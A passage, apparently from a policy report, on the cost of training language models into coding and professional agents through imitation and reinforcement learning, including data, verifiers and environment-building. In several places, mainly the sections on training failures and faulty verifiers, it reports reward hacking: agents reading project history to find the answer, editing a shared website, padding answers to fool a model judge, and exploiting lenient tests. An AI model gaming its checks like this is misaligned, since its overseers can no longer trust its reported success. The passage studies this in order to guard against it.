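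In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder, the same model that Pan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues had trained. Imitation alone, on about 60,000 trajectories, raised its score from 6.2% to 57.8%, although the gains leveled off after 48,000. Leaving out tasks that the teachers always or never solved added 3.6 points to the final score.

In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories, aiming for an agent that could do more than repair software. The trajectories came from tasks that included computing questions people had posted online.

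| Report | Starting model | Teacher | Trajectories | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 491 | 7.0 | 20.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | 6.8 | 40.2 |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.6 | about 60,000 | 6.2 | 57.8 |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | GLM-4.6 | 25,224 | 24.4 | 49.5 |
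| Raoof and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | GLM-4.7 | 100,000 | 29.1 | 54.0 |
| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 155,144 | unclear | 59.4 |

The first three rows are the most useful for judging certificates because they start from the same weights. An official who tested Qwen2.5-Coder at the end of 2024 and looked up what imitation had achieved with it would have found 20.6%. Just over a year later the figure was 57.8%, or 61.4% with reinforcement learning added. Different harnesses and context windows explain some of the rise, but it came largely from better teachers and more data that other people had produced.

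*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports the highest score among these papers, with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct rising from 22.0% to 64.0% after training on a much larger supply of software tasks.

The "before" column needs some care because reported baselines differ. OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker Agent v1*, a page describing an earlier model from the same project as Raoof and colleagues, lists the untrained Qwen3-32B at 5.7% in the Terminus-2 harness. A final score of 54% is therefore a gain of either 25 or 48 points, depending on the baseline. (Together AI reports its model as "23.0% above the base model", but doesn't give the base score or make clear whether it means percentage points.) The score after training is a better guide than the gain to whether a model has crossed a regulator's threshold.

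Together AI warns that a model trained on bug fixes in one harness may do worse in other harnesses and on other kinds of tasks. The harness problem looks fairly easy to get around. Shen and colleagues wrote a small program that translates between SERA's tool format and Claude Code's, although the model still sometimes calls a "submit" tool that Claude Code does not have.

Raoof and colleagues have the best evidence on other kinds of work, because they set aside five benchmarks until they had finished designing their data. Training raised the score from 6.8% to 47.8% on tasks with medical records, from 9.3% to 44.0% on financial research, from 9.7% to 23.6% on general assistant questions, and only from 28.9% to 32.4% on a set of code-editing exercises. Each figure is the model's better score from two harnesses. A regulator who certifies tools cares about long tasks in general, so the medical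 and financial results are more worrying than another few points on software repair.

### Which trajectories matter

Raoof and colleagues also ran more than 100 controlled experiments, most of which changed one part of the recipe at a time. For each of these they fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 trajectories.

The source of the tasks made the largest difference. Of 95 sources, SWE-smith's artificial bugs produced the best score on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, at 32.3%. Questions from Super User, a help forum for computer users, produced the best results on command-line work. Five of AgentTuning's six task sets from 2023 ranked 88th or lower, and the one about operating systems came last, with 0% on software repair. Having trajectories is therefore not enough, and some of the older published ones are close to useless for training agents on these tasks.

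Training on trajectories of at least five turns produced a software repair score of 24.7%, compared with 19.3% for a random selection containing the same total amount of text. Recording more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping somewhere between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories. Scores continued to rise when a language model rewrote 997 of the original questions into more than 21,000 variants, even though the underlying problems were the same.

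GPT-5.3-Codex outperformed the four other teachers on the benchmarks but was the worst at teaching. Its student solved 21.7% of the software tasks and 3.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the student of GLM-4.7, an older and weaker open-weight model, solved 28.0% and 8.6%. Raoof and colleagues do not establish why. One possible reason is that companies often hide their models' full reasoning, which Shen and colleagues found to be essential.

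### What the prices leave out

One successful training run can disprove a reach certificate. These reports are much weaker evidence, however, of what a newcomer should expect to spend, because a published cost usually covers only the run that worked.

Finding a good recipe can cost far more. Each of Raoof and colleagues' 10,000-trajectory runs took 160 processor-hours, so comparing the 95 task sources took about 15,200. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $30,000, not counting the cost of producing the 950,000 trajectories with the teacher. The $2,000 excludes salaries and the 78 experimental conditions that Shen and colleagues tested, with three runs of each. Teams that give up on training an agent rarely publish, so these reports don't show how often such attempts fail.

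These omissions matter less to a regulator than to an accountant. Once the first team has paid to find a training recipe and published it, often with the data, later teams pay only for the final run.

That holds only if the recipe works on the new model, and sometimes it doesn't. SWE-smith's data raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score by 33 points in the original work. When Shen and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-32B, the model scored 25.3%, barely above the 24.4% it scored without the training. Anyone converting a newly certified tool might have to repeat part of the search, and the published price would then be too low.

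### The dependence on a teacher

Every run in the table above used a teacher that could already act as an agent. Shen and colleagues' figure of $0.17 per trajectory covers running the teacher, GLM-4.6 (357 billion parameters), and training the student. It excludes what GLM-4.6's developer spent on making it an agent.

The teacher's ability also limits the student's. In Shen and colleagues' tests, GLM-4.6 solved 60.8% of the tasks and its student 49.5%, while GLM-4.5-Air solved 50.5% and its student 46.6%. The two teachers worked equally well for small datasets, but GLM-4.6 worked better for large ones.

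Pan and colleagues tried training without a teacher by fine-tuning their trained 32-billion-parameter model on its own attempts at the tasks. This did not work in OpenHands, the general-purpose harness they used for their main results. It did help in Moatless Tools, a harness whose human designers laid out the stages of a repair in advance. There, a model trained on its own successful attempts reached 19.7% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of tasks.

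Imitation would cost more if nobody had already built an agent. Someone would first have to produce a teacher by reinforcement learning, pay people to record their own work step by step, or put a strong conversational model in a harness and keep the attempts that pass the tests. Pan and colleagues did something close to the third. One of their teachers, GPT-4o, solved only 23.0% of SWE-bench Verified in the harness that Yang and colleagues used. A mediocre agent can therefore serve as the first teacher, though the student it helped to train reached only 20.6%. It is unknown how much it would cost to improve from there without a better teacher, and the answer would matter a great deal if only tools had been certified and released.

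Many existing models can serve as teachers. Some projects still pay for commercial ones. *SWE-Next* (2026), for example, trained two small models on eight processors using 3,700 trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. But cutting off access to commercial models would do little to prevent this kind of training, because the best teacher in Raoof and colleagues' comparison was an open-weight model that anyone can run privately.

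Someone training a new agent may not need to run a teacher model, because others have already published trajectories. Shen and colleagues have published more than 200,000, Together AI 258,000 and Raoof and colleagues 100,000. Training accounts for only $0.056 of the cost of each SERA trajectory, so fine-tuning another 32-billion-parameter model on 25,224 of the published ones would cost about $1,400.

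## Reports of training agents by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, so it gives the best evidence of what people could do if developers had only ever released tools. But it takes far more computation than training by imitation.

The first open reference point is DeepSWE-Preview, a coding agent that Together AI and a research team called Agentica released in July 2025 with its code and training data. As Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) explains, they began with Qwen3-32B and used only reinforcement learning. (An unrelated benchmark from 2026 is also called DeepSWE.)

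### One run from start to finish

The team used about 4,500 real repair tasks, none of them from projects in SWE-bench Verified. Each training step used 64 tasks, and the model attempted each one eight times. Every attempt needed its own sandbox, an isolated copy of the project, so 512 sandboxes ran at once. This load, together with parallel experiments, crashed the program that managed the sandboxes, so the team had to spread the sandboxes over a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 processor cores.

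When the model marked a task as finished, the software ran a selection of the project's tests. The reward for an attempt was 1 if every test passed within five minutes, and 0 otherwise.

The next step was to compare the eight attempts at each task. The team used a variant of GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the other seven attempts and does not divide by the standard deviation:

A = reward − mean reward of the other attempts

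If two of the eight attempts pass, each success has an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each failure has 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. If only one passes, its advantage is 1, which is 17% more than each success gets when two pass. The increase is about 50% under the standard formula, so the hardest tasks have less influence on the weights here than they would under that formula.

Finally, the training software used these advantages to update the weights. It skipped the text the tools had returned, because the model hadn't written it. The updated model then attempted the next 64 tasks.

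After about 200 such steps, which took six days on 64 H100 processors, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42.2%, averaged over 16 evaluations. At 512 attempts per step, the model made roughly 102,000 attempts, or nearly three passes through the tasks.

Together AI gives examples of the trained agent thinking through unusual inputs and running a project's existing tests before submitting a repair. These are anecdotes, but *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar change in a later run. The share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%.

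### Starting from a model's own successes

In August 2025, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues at the cloud company Nebius reported a larger run, also without a teacher, in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Its main problem was formatting. It would reason correctly about the next step but then write the command in a form the harness couldn't parse, or issue several commands at once.

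The researchers added a worked example to the prompt and had the model attempt 7,249 tasks ten times each. About 9% of the attempts passed the tests. They fine-tuned the model on these 6,548 successes, leaving out the turns with formatting errors, and its score rose to 20.5% when tested without the example in the prompt. Pan and colleagues had tried something similar in OpenHands without success, but they had far fewer tasks and used a model already trained to imitate a teacher model.

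Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 35.7%. In each round the model made ten attempts at each of 300 tasks, and long attempts lost part of their reward:

penalty = (10 − turns) / (40 − 10), for attempts of ten turns or more

An attempt of 25 turns scored 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it succeeded and −0.5 if it failed. In a second stage, the researchers doubled the context window and the turn limit and removed tasks that had become too easy or that the model had never solved. The model's final score was 39.0%.

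The model improved from 14.5% to 35.0% and from 14.6% to 31.7% on two sets of newer tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, so memorized solutions probably don't explain the gain. The second stage made no clear difference on these tasks. It added three points on SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers tested the earlier version with a shorter context window, which may partly explain the difference.

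These two runs are partial evidence of how far a mediocre agent could improve if no better teacher existed. In both, a model went from solving fewer than a quarter of the tasks to solving about 40%, close to what Yang and colleagues achieved with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a teacher.

### Dividing the work with imitation

When a teacher model is available, most teams use both imitation and reinforcement learning. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide computing between the two. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the larger Llama 3.3 70B on web browser tasks, then switched to reinforcement learning at a different point in each run. The tasks came from MiniWoB++, a set of short exercises, and WorkArena, a set of office tasks such as ordering equipment. The table gives success rates, in percent, on new versions of the training tasks.

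| Training | MiniWoB++ | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.5 | 8.0 |
| Imitation | 55.2 | 28.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.2 | 35.4 |
| The teacher itself | 63.2 | 36.0 |

Reinforcement learning alone produced no improvement on WorkArena, where the untrained model rarely succeeded. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, also failed to improve. This fits the fact that a group of attempts provides no training signal when all of them fail. But Golubev and colleagues' model improved from a starting score that was only slightly higher, so a low starting score needn't rule out training without a teacher if the model can first learn from its own rare successes.

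On MiniWoB++, the combination matched the best result from imitation alone with about 55% of the computing, or 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations instead of 11 × 10¹⁸. These totals include the teacher's failed attempts, but not the search through 1,370 training configurations for good settings. Switching from imitation to reinforcement learning worked best when done early, but not immediately.

That ratio may not apply to software repair. The web tasks took at most about ten steps, and reinforcement learning helped less on unfamiliar tasks. On types of WorkArena tasks that were not in the training data, it added only 2.4 points to the score from imitation, which is within the noise.

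Together AI's DeepSWE team applied reinforcement learning to four versions of Qwen3-32B already trained to imitate Claude models, and none had improved after 100 iterations. The team does not explain why. Imitation may have narrowed the range of things the models would try, since Vattikonda and colleagues observed that it makes a model's output much less varied. But Hou and colleagues and Song and colleagues each gained about three points by adding reinforcement learning after imitation, so the combination doesn't always fail.

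The combination can also start from a base model. Kuaishou's *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) describes training the base version of Qwen3-8B on 2.4 billion tokens of agent data, then applying reinforcement learning. To provide more frequent feedback, the company also rewarded individual tool calls when it knew the correct call.

### Why long tasks are slow

Attempts at the same task can take very different amounts of time. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average attempt took about 15 minutes, but one in a hundred took more than 53 minutes. The agent's own work took up 91% of the average time, while setting up the sandbox and running the tests took little.

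If training waits for a whole batch of attempts to finish, expensive processors sit idle until the slowest attempt ends. Du and colleagues found 31 such stalls in a set of attempts run this way, with a median length of 39 minutes and a maximum of 136. Golubev and colleagues accepted this idle time so that every attempt came from the latest version of the model.

The alternative is to start a new attempt as soon as another finishes, and to update the weights in parallel. Some attempts then come from a slightly outdated model, and the training method has to correct for that. In a comparison by Du and colleagues, this asynchronous method completed seven steps in 7.5 hours, while the synchronous one completed three. The asynchronous run had faster processors for updating the weights. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that a step takes 1.0 hour with the asynchronous method and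 1.9 hours with the synchronous one.

Even with asynchronous training, the processors that update the weights spent 41% of their time waiting for attempts in the OpenHands harness and 66% in Claude Code. Successful training can make the problem worse, because agents learn to work for longer. The OpenHands agent's average rose from 47 to 83 turns per attempt.

### How training goes wrong

Many failures come from a mismatch between two pieces of software, one that runs the model during attempts and one that updates its weights. For each token, the update depends on a ratio:

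ρ = probability under the current weights / probability when the model wrote the token

Training limits the effect of large changes in ρ so that no single update changes the weights too much. In the first stage of Golubev and colleagues' training, the limits were 0.8 and 1.3. If the recorded probability is wrong, ρ is wrong too, and the update moves the weights in the wrong direction.

This happened to Golubev and colleagues when a routine software upgrade turned on a filter that stopped the model from choosing unlikely tokens. Scores improved at first, then fell after five to ten iterations, and recovered once the researchers turned the filter off. Du and colleagues had a similar problem with a model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. A bug shifted the record of the chosen subnetworks by one token. This cut the correlation between the two sets of probabilities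 from above 0.99 to 0.75, although the software appeared to work normally.

A training run can also collapse. In one of Du and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average attempt shrank from 19 turns to one, and the average reward fell from 0.35 to 0.05. The model had begun writing its commands as ordinary text instead of calling the tools. Nearly every group then failed completely, so the model had almost no signal to recover from.

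Practitioners disagree about some of the remedies. Together AI excluded attempts that ran out of time, turns or context, because an agent might find the right repair by luck and then keep making random edits. Golubev and colleagues object that many of these attempts are loops and that a model learns to avoid loops only if training penalizes them.

Models also learn to cheat. Before Du and colleagues added defenses, agents read the project's version history at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. That history can reveal the official repair. A web agent trained by Vattikonda and colleagues edited its homepage to add a direct link to an order form. The change persisted and caused other agents to fail.

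### Runs on newer models

By 2026, researchers were starting from models that were already agents, so their runs are only indirect evidence about converting a tool.

Du and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B separately in three harnesses, using 2,699 tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. The higher figures are the best scores from repeated tests during each training run, so they somewhat overstate the model's performance. In OpenHands, the model scored 68.6% on the last of 26 tests. The researchers ran each main configuration only once.

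The choice of tasks mattered a great deal. In screening tests, a model failed all four attempts at 72.7% of the candidate tasks and succeeded every time at another 13.4%. Training on a random sample of the candidates produced no improvement.

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to get more out of failed attempts. The system saves the sandbox's disk and the conversation after every turn, so a new attempt can resume partway through an old one. For each task, the model makes two attempts from the beginning and three more from a saved point in each. If both original attempts fail, the model reviews them along with the test results, chooses where to resume and writes a better next step. The system then trains the model on that step with the review removed, so the model learns to take it without help. Hou and colleagues used a similar remedy for failed groups but relied on a stronger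 model.

The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B in this way and compared it with ordinary GRPO on the same 2,115 tasks. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE (the 2026 benchmark) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 37.2 | 49.4 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 74.5 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| SPROUT | 84.3 | 40.7 | 64.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made this model worse on two of the three benchmarks. SPROUT improved all three scores and reduced the time per step from 3.77 to 2.28 hours. But the benchmarks are small, and the gain on DeepSWE amounts to about four of its 113 tasks.

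Small models can benefit too. *Tmax* (2026) reports a score of 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for a 9-billion-parameter model, and describes a method that worked on models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters.

Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 1,928 tasks in consulting, banking and corporate law. The model's score on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. The report concludes that data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Mercor sells training tasks of this kind, so it has an interest in both the result and the conclusion, but it has released the training code, the model's weights and records of the evaluation.

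The guide is most useful on the preparation for training. Before the main run, the team tested whether a smaller model could learn just 32 tasks, which exposed a faulty method of grading edited files. The team also read failed attempts and repaired the harness, including a presentation tool that returned an empty result even when it had worked. These repairs raised the smaller model's average reward from 22.7% to 28.7% without any training.

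### Whether gains carry over to other harnesses

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tested whether training an agent in several harnesses improves its performance in one it hasn't seen. They collected attempts from four harnesses and used them to train a version of Qwen3-8B already trained by imitation. Two ways of calculating the advantages produced average gains of 0.48 and 0.77 points in the training harnesses, but neither produced a significant gain in the unseen fifth harness. Average scores varied much more between harnesses, from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands.

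This experiment was a weak test of reinforcement learning. The model learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts at only 183 tasks, whereas the other teams collected new attempts as their models improved. Because the model gained so little in the training harnesses, there was little improvement to carry over.

Results from stronger models are mixed. Du and colleagues tested KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, which another company had trained by imitation and reinforcement learning. It beat its starting model by 3.4 points in Claude Code but trailed it by 0.4 points in OpenHands. Mercor found that its models kept most of their gains when it replaced the training harness with OpenCode and also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

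As with imitation, an official who tests the model in a harness it was not trained in could therefore miss much of what training added. People who want an agent can keep using the harness in which they trained it.

### What a run costs

The DeepSWE-Preview run used 64 processors for six days, or 144 hours:

64 × 144 = 9,216 processor-hours

At an assumed $2.08 an hour, the run would cost about $19,200. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives prices of $1.70 to $2.35 an hour for one-year H100 contracts between October 2025 and March 2026. Short rentals often cost more. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* cites a market median of about $3.39, which would bring the total to $31,200. At the lowest and highest rates in IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), the run would cost $13,700 and $64,300.

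The $19,200 cost comes to 19 cents for each of about 102,000 attempts, close to the 17 cents that Shen and colleagues paid for each SERA trajectory. Reinforcement learning was expensive mainly because it needed so many attempts, while SERA reached a slightly higher score with 7,400 trajectories.

The $19,200 leaves out several other costs:

- **Failed runs.** The four unsuccessful models that had imitated Claude went through at least 400 iterations between them, compared with about 200 in the final run. If each iteration cost the same, these failures alone used twice as much computing as the run that worked.
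- **Sandboxes.** Running 1,000 ordinary processor cores for six days would add about $6,000 at an assumed four cents per core-hour.
- **Tasks.** The DeepSWE team took its tasks from an existing collection. Preparing new ones can take more computing than training on them. Du and colleagues' screening required about 87,000 attempts, while their training runs used about 65,000 each.
- **Staff.** Together AI lists eight major contributors, whose salaries for even a few weeks would probably exceed the price of the processors.

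As with imitation, reusing published code and tasks can avoid much of this. The table compares runs that all started from Qwen3-32B. The figure for SkyRL-Agent comes from Shen and colleagues.

| Method | Run | Before (%) | After (%) | Cost | Cost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Shen and colleagues, 400 trajectories | 24.4 | 33.5 | $75 | $8 |
| Imitation | Shen and colleagues, 7,400 trajectories | 24.4 | 44.0 | $1,382 | $71 |
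| Imitation | Shen and colleagues, best model | 24.4 | 49.5 | $4,300 to $7,200 | $170 to $290 |
| Imitation | Together AI, CoderForge-Preview | unclear | 59.4 | $130,000 plus training | unclear |
| Reinforcement learning | SkyRL-Agent | 24.4 | 39.4 | $9,202 | $610 |
| Reinforcement learning | Together AI, DeepSWE-Preview | 23.0 | 42.2 | about $19,200 | $1,000 |

Imitation reached scores around 40% at roughly a tenth of the cost of reinforcement learning. But the two reinforcement learning runs had no teacher, so their prices better indicate what training an agent would cost if only tools were available. Even those prices may be too low, because Qwen3-32B could already solve nearly a quarter of the tasks.

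The cost of training an agent to a given score has fallen quickly. Reaching about 40% cost $19,200 in July 2025, $9,200 with SkyRL-Agent later that year and less than $1,400 with SERA in 2026. Part of that fall came from switching to imitation. Costs fell even though processors became more expensive; SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for H100s rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026.

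It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning itself is still getting cheaper. Liu and colleagues cut the time per step by 40%, from 30 processor-hours to 18 on their eight processors, but they don't give the number of steps. Du and colleagues and Mercor don't give total costs either. A regulator who set a fine-tuning budget of $10,000 in July 2025 would have judged DeepSWE-Preview's score out of reach, but within a year that budget would have been enough to reach it several times over.

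## Whether training environments are the bottleneck

Most of the training runs described so far used tasks that somebody else had built. Anyone who wants an agent for a field without such tasks has to build them, and some researchers think this is now the hardest part. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUA-Gym* that the supply of tasks with automatic checks has repeatedly determined the speed of progress in mathematics, programming and command-line work. If that holds for other fields, a model that is easy to turn into a coding agent might still be hard to turn into a legal or financial one.

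### What someone has to build

Wang and colleagues train agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. They split each task into an instruction, a starting state and a reward function (the verifier). The agent also needs tools for changing that state. For reinforcement learning, software must reset the state exactly, because the model attempts each task several times and the attempts can be compared fairly only if they all start from the same state.

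For programming tasks, much of the difficulty is in setting up the starting state. *SWE-World* (2026) distinguishes a simple sandbox, where an agent can read and edit files, from a full container, where it can also run the project's code and tests. Every project has its own installation steps, and they break easily. Containers also take up a lot of storage. In *RepoForge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put the average at 1.4 gigabytes per task, which would have come to more than 10 terabytes for their 7,304 tasks. They cut the average to 102 megabytes by letting tasks share containers.

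Contract review has the opposite problem. Suppose a company wants an agent to check suppliers' contracts against its purchasing policy, mark each clause that breaks the policy and propose better wording. The starting state is a folder containing the contract and the policy, which software can restore instantly. The tools only need to search and edit documents, and a language model can draft as many realistic contracts as the trainer wants.

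The verifier is the hard part to build. A builder could adapt SWE-smith's method of inserting bugs by taking a contract that follows the policy, replacing a liability cap of one year's fees with unlimited liability, and checking whether the agent marks that clause. But an agent could pass every such test by marking every clause, so the verifier has to deduct points for false alarms. It will then also penalize an agent that marks a real problem the builder missed. Checking the agent's proposed wording is harder still. A text match would reject a cap at "the fees paid in the previous twelve months", even though it may be as good as the policy's own phrase. A language model asked whether the wording is reasonable might accept a cap even if broad exceptions made it worthless.

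Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), the company's account of training an agent for professional work, has a similar example from finance. The task is to advise a board on a forecast, and Paper Instruments compares three complete answers with three incomplete ones. A criterion that requires the phrase "sole forecast basis" and a particular order of points rejects two of the complete answers. A criterion that requires only "a useful forecast update" accepts all six. The criterion that works specifies what the board can approve now and what has to wait for its lawyers. A person or a model has to write criteria that precise for every task.

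### Mining, synthesis and paid experts

Programmers have already done much of this work without intending to, because public code repositories contain a huge number of past fixes, many of them with tests. To turn a fix into a task, a builder restores the project to its state before the fix, installs its dependencies, and confirms that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. One collection of these tasks, SWE-rebench, has about 21,300 from 3,500 projects. Another, R2E-Gym, starts from code changes and has a language model write the problem descriptions. One subset of it has 4,600 tasks from ten projects.

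*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of what it costs to mine code changes for training environments. The team ran language-model agents on 64 machines for about two weeks, working through 572,114 proposed code changes. About 8% of these yielded working environments, 45,320 in total, for $891,000, or $19.66 per environment.

Many of these were still poor training material. Sometimes the original change didn't fix the problem in the description, and sometimes the description revealed the answer. In one task, the issue required checking a full identifier, but the test accepted its first seven characters. To screen the collection, Fu and colleagues had GLM-4.7 attempt every task four times and kept the successful trajectories from tasks it had solved once or twice. This cost another $576,000 and left about 9,000 environments, bringing the total cost to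 about $163 per environment kept.

Outside programming, there is much less existing material to turn into training environments, so builders have turned to generating them with models. This did not work well in 2025. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built the 400 reasoning environments in *RLVE* by hand because the leading models they tried struggled to write clear instructions and reliable verifiers.

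A year later, Wang and colleagues had models do nearly all of the work. One agent creates the starting state and an example of the finished state. A second agent writes the verifier without seeing the first agent's scripts, since a verifier based on them would tend to check how the example was made instead of whether the task was done. Both agents repeat their work until the verifier can tell the starting state from the finished one. Other models then vote on whether the task is clear and hard to cheat on, and a teacher model attempts it. This produced 32,112 tasks in 110 applications. Models also built 94 of these applications as imitation websites, because real websites have logins and usage limits and can't be reset.

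*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach for agents that work through software tools instead of a screen. Models generated 191 small systems in areas such as healthcare, insurance and travel, each with its own records, rules and tools. The researchers also connected some of these systems, so an agent might have to look something up in one and use it to change a record in another.

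Experts are the most expensive source of tasks. Wang and colleagues estimate that an expert needs hours to write one computer-use task by hand. Chen and colleagues put the cost of having experts label the quality and difficulty of existing programming tasks at more than $15,000 per thousand. The table shows what 2,000 tasks would cost by each method. The last row assumes five hours of work per task at $100 an hour.

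| Method | Cost per task | Cost of 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting bugs (Yang and colleagues) | $0.03 | $54 |
| Mining past fixes, before screening (Fu and colleagues) | $19.66 | $39,000 |
| Mining past fixes, after screening (Fu and colleagues) | $163 | $326,000 |
| Writing by experts | $500 | $1,000,000 |

The screened price includes about 13,000 trajectories ready for training, so it overstates the cost of the environments alone. Price is also a poor guide to usefulness. SWE-smith's bugs, at three cents each, ranked first for software repair in Raoof and colleagues' comparison.

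### Training on professional judgment

Paper Instruments tried to do without experts in finance, law, consulting and operations. It rejected expert-written tasks on the grounds that they are expensive to produce in enough variety and that narrow grading criteria would still exclude defensible answers. It also rejected records of real users because users leave too much unsaid. For example, someone who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue. A reward based on that ranking would punish an agent that reasonably ranked the companies by market value.

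The company instead generated all its tasks and grading criteria synthetically. A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the marks combine into a reward. After reinforcement learning on these tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash improved on all six professional benchmarks the company ran, by an average of 4.1 points. On the company's internal tests, the trained model came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $6.96 for Opus.

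The vendor is describing its own product, partly using its own tests. The starting model was also a strong agent. Hugging Face lists GLM-5.3 Flash at 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, well above the 64.0 that Liu and colleagues' model reached after training. A gain of 4.1 points could mean that the synthetic tasks taught little, or that the model had little left to learn from them. Either way, it is weak evidence about what the same tasks would do for a model that had never worked as an agent. Mercor's expert tasks produced a larger gain, but from a much lower starting score and on a different test, so the two results don't show whether the expert tasks were better.

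### When the verifier is wrong

A cheap environment is of little use if its verifier rewards the wrong thing, and audits keep finding such verifiers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports Rajan's finding that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept an incorrect patch, even though engineers had screened the benchmark by hand. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an audit in which leading models, given only the task description, found ways to cheat on 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%). It also cites a check of 150 failed attempts on five computer-use benchmarks, in which 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong.

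Random verifier errors do little harm. If a verifier passes 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, correct attempts still score higher on average, so training still improves the model, only more slowly. A consistent loophole is much worse. If editing the test file always earns a pass, cheating scores 1.0 and honest success averages only 0.9, so training favors cheating. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* describes an experiment in which making half of the training verifiers too lenient lowered the model's true ability by 7 points.

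In a training run reported in *Gaia2* (2026), a language model judged some of the agent's answers, and the agent learned to fill them with increasingly complicated code until the judge passed answers it should have failed. A check on the style of the answers stopped this. The fix was easy once the researchers had seen the problem, but in contract review many answers would have to be judged this way, and a bad clause is harder to spot than misplaced code.

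A verifier that checks only the result cannot detect some faults. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that an agent can pass the tests by finding the original fix online, and the final code looks the same as if it had worked out the fix itself, so the paper adds a second model that monitors the agent's behavior during training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own verifiers, which cannot distinguish a careful edit from one that destroyed a file and rebuilt it.

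Builders can catch many of these faults early by attacking a verifier before they train on it, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends. Flawed verifiers make good agents harder to build, but they don't prevent useful training, since the coding agents in earlier sections improved on tasks of this kind.

### More environments or better ones

If environments were the bottleneck, adding more of them should help even when the amount of training stays the same. In the cleanest test, Zeng and colleagues trained four models in the same way on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Every model did better with more environments. A single environment could already generate unlimited problems, so the gains came from variety rather than extra data. But the environments were puzzles that a model answers in one go, such as sorting numbers or solving a Sudoku, so they differ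 considerably from agent work.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with computer-use agents. They trained a model to imitate 3,000 trajectories from 10 environments, 3,000 from 80 environments, or 6,000 from the same 80. Going from 10 environments to 80 helped modestly, and doubling the trajectories helped considerably more. They conclude that more trajectories cannot make up for a lack of variety, but they never tested 6,000 trajectories from only 10 environments. Their results fit the simpler reading that, past a certain point, collecting more trajectories helps more than building more environments.

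Training on more environments can even hurt performance. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, collected 200 visual environments and varied how many they used while holding total computing fixed. Performance rose and fell unpredictably. They then chose 30 environments that covered a wide range of skills, leaving out those that pulled the model's weights in conflicting directions. The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter model did in environments it had not trained in, with a success rate in the first column and a normalized score in the second.

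| Training environments | One-step tasks | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 200 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 at random, balanced by category | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 chosen for skills | 23.2 | 17.0 |

With a fixed training budget, a model gets less practice in each of 200 environments than in each of 30, and Zhu and colleagues accept that it may not have had enough in some. A developer with more computing power might therefore get more out of the full set. The environments also conflicted mostly when their tasks were visual. When the researchers converted the same tasks to text, a model trained on all of them together performed only 1.3% worse than separately trained models, compared with 10.7% worse for the visual versions.

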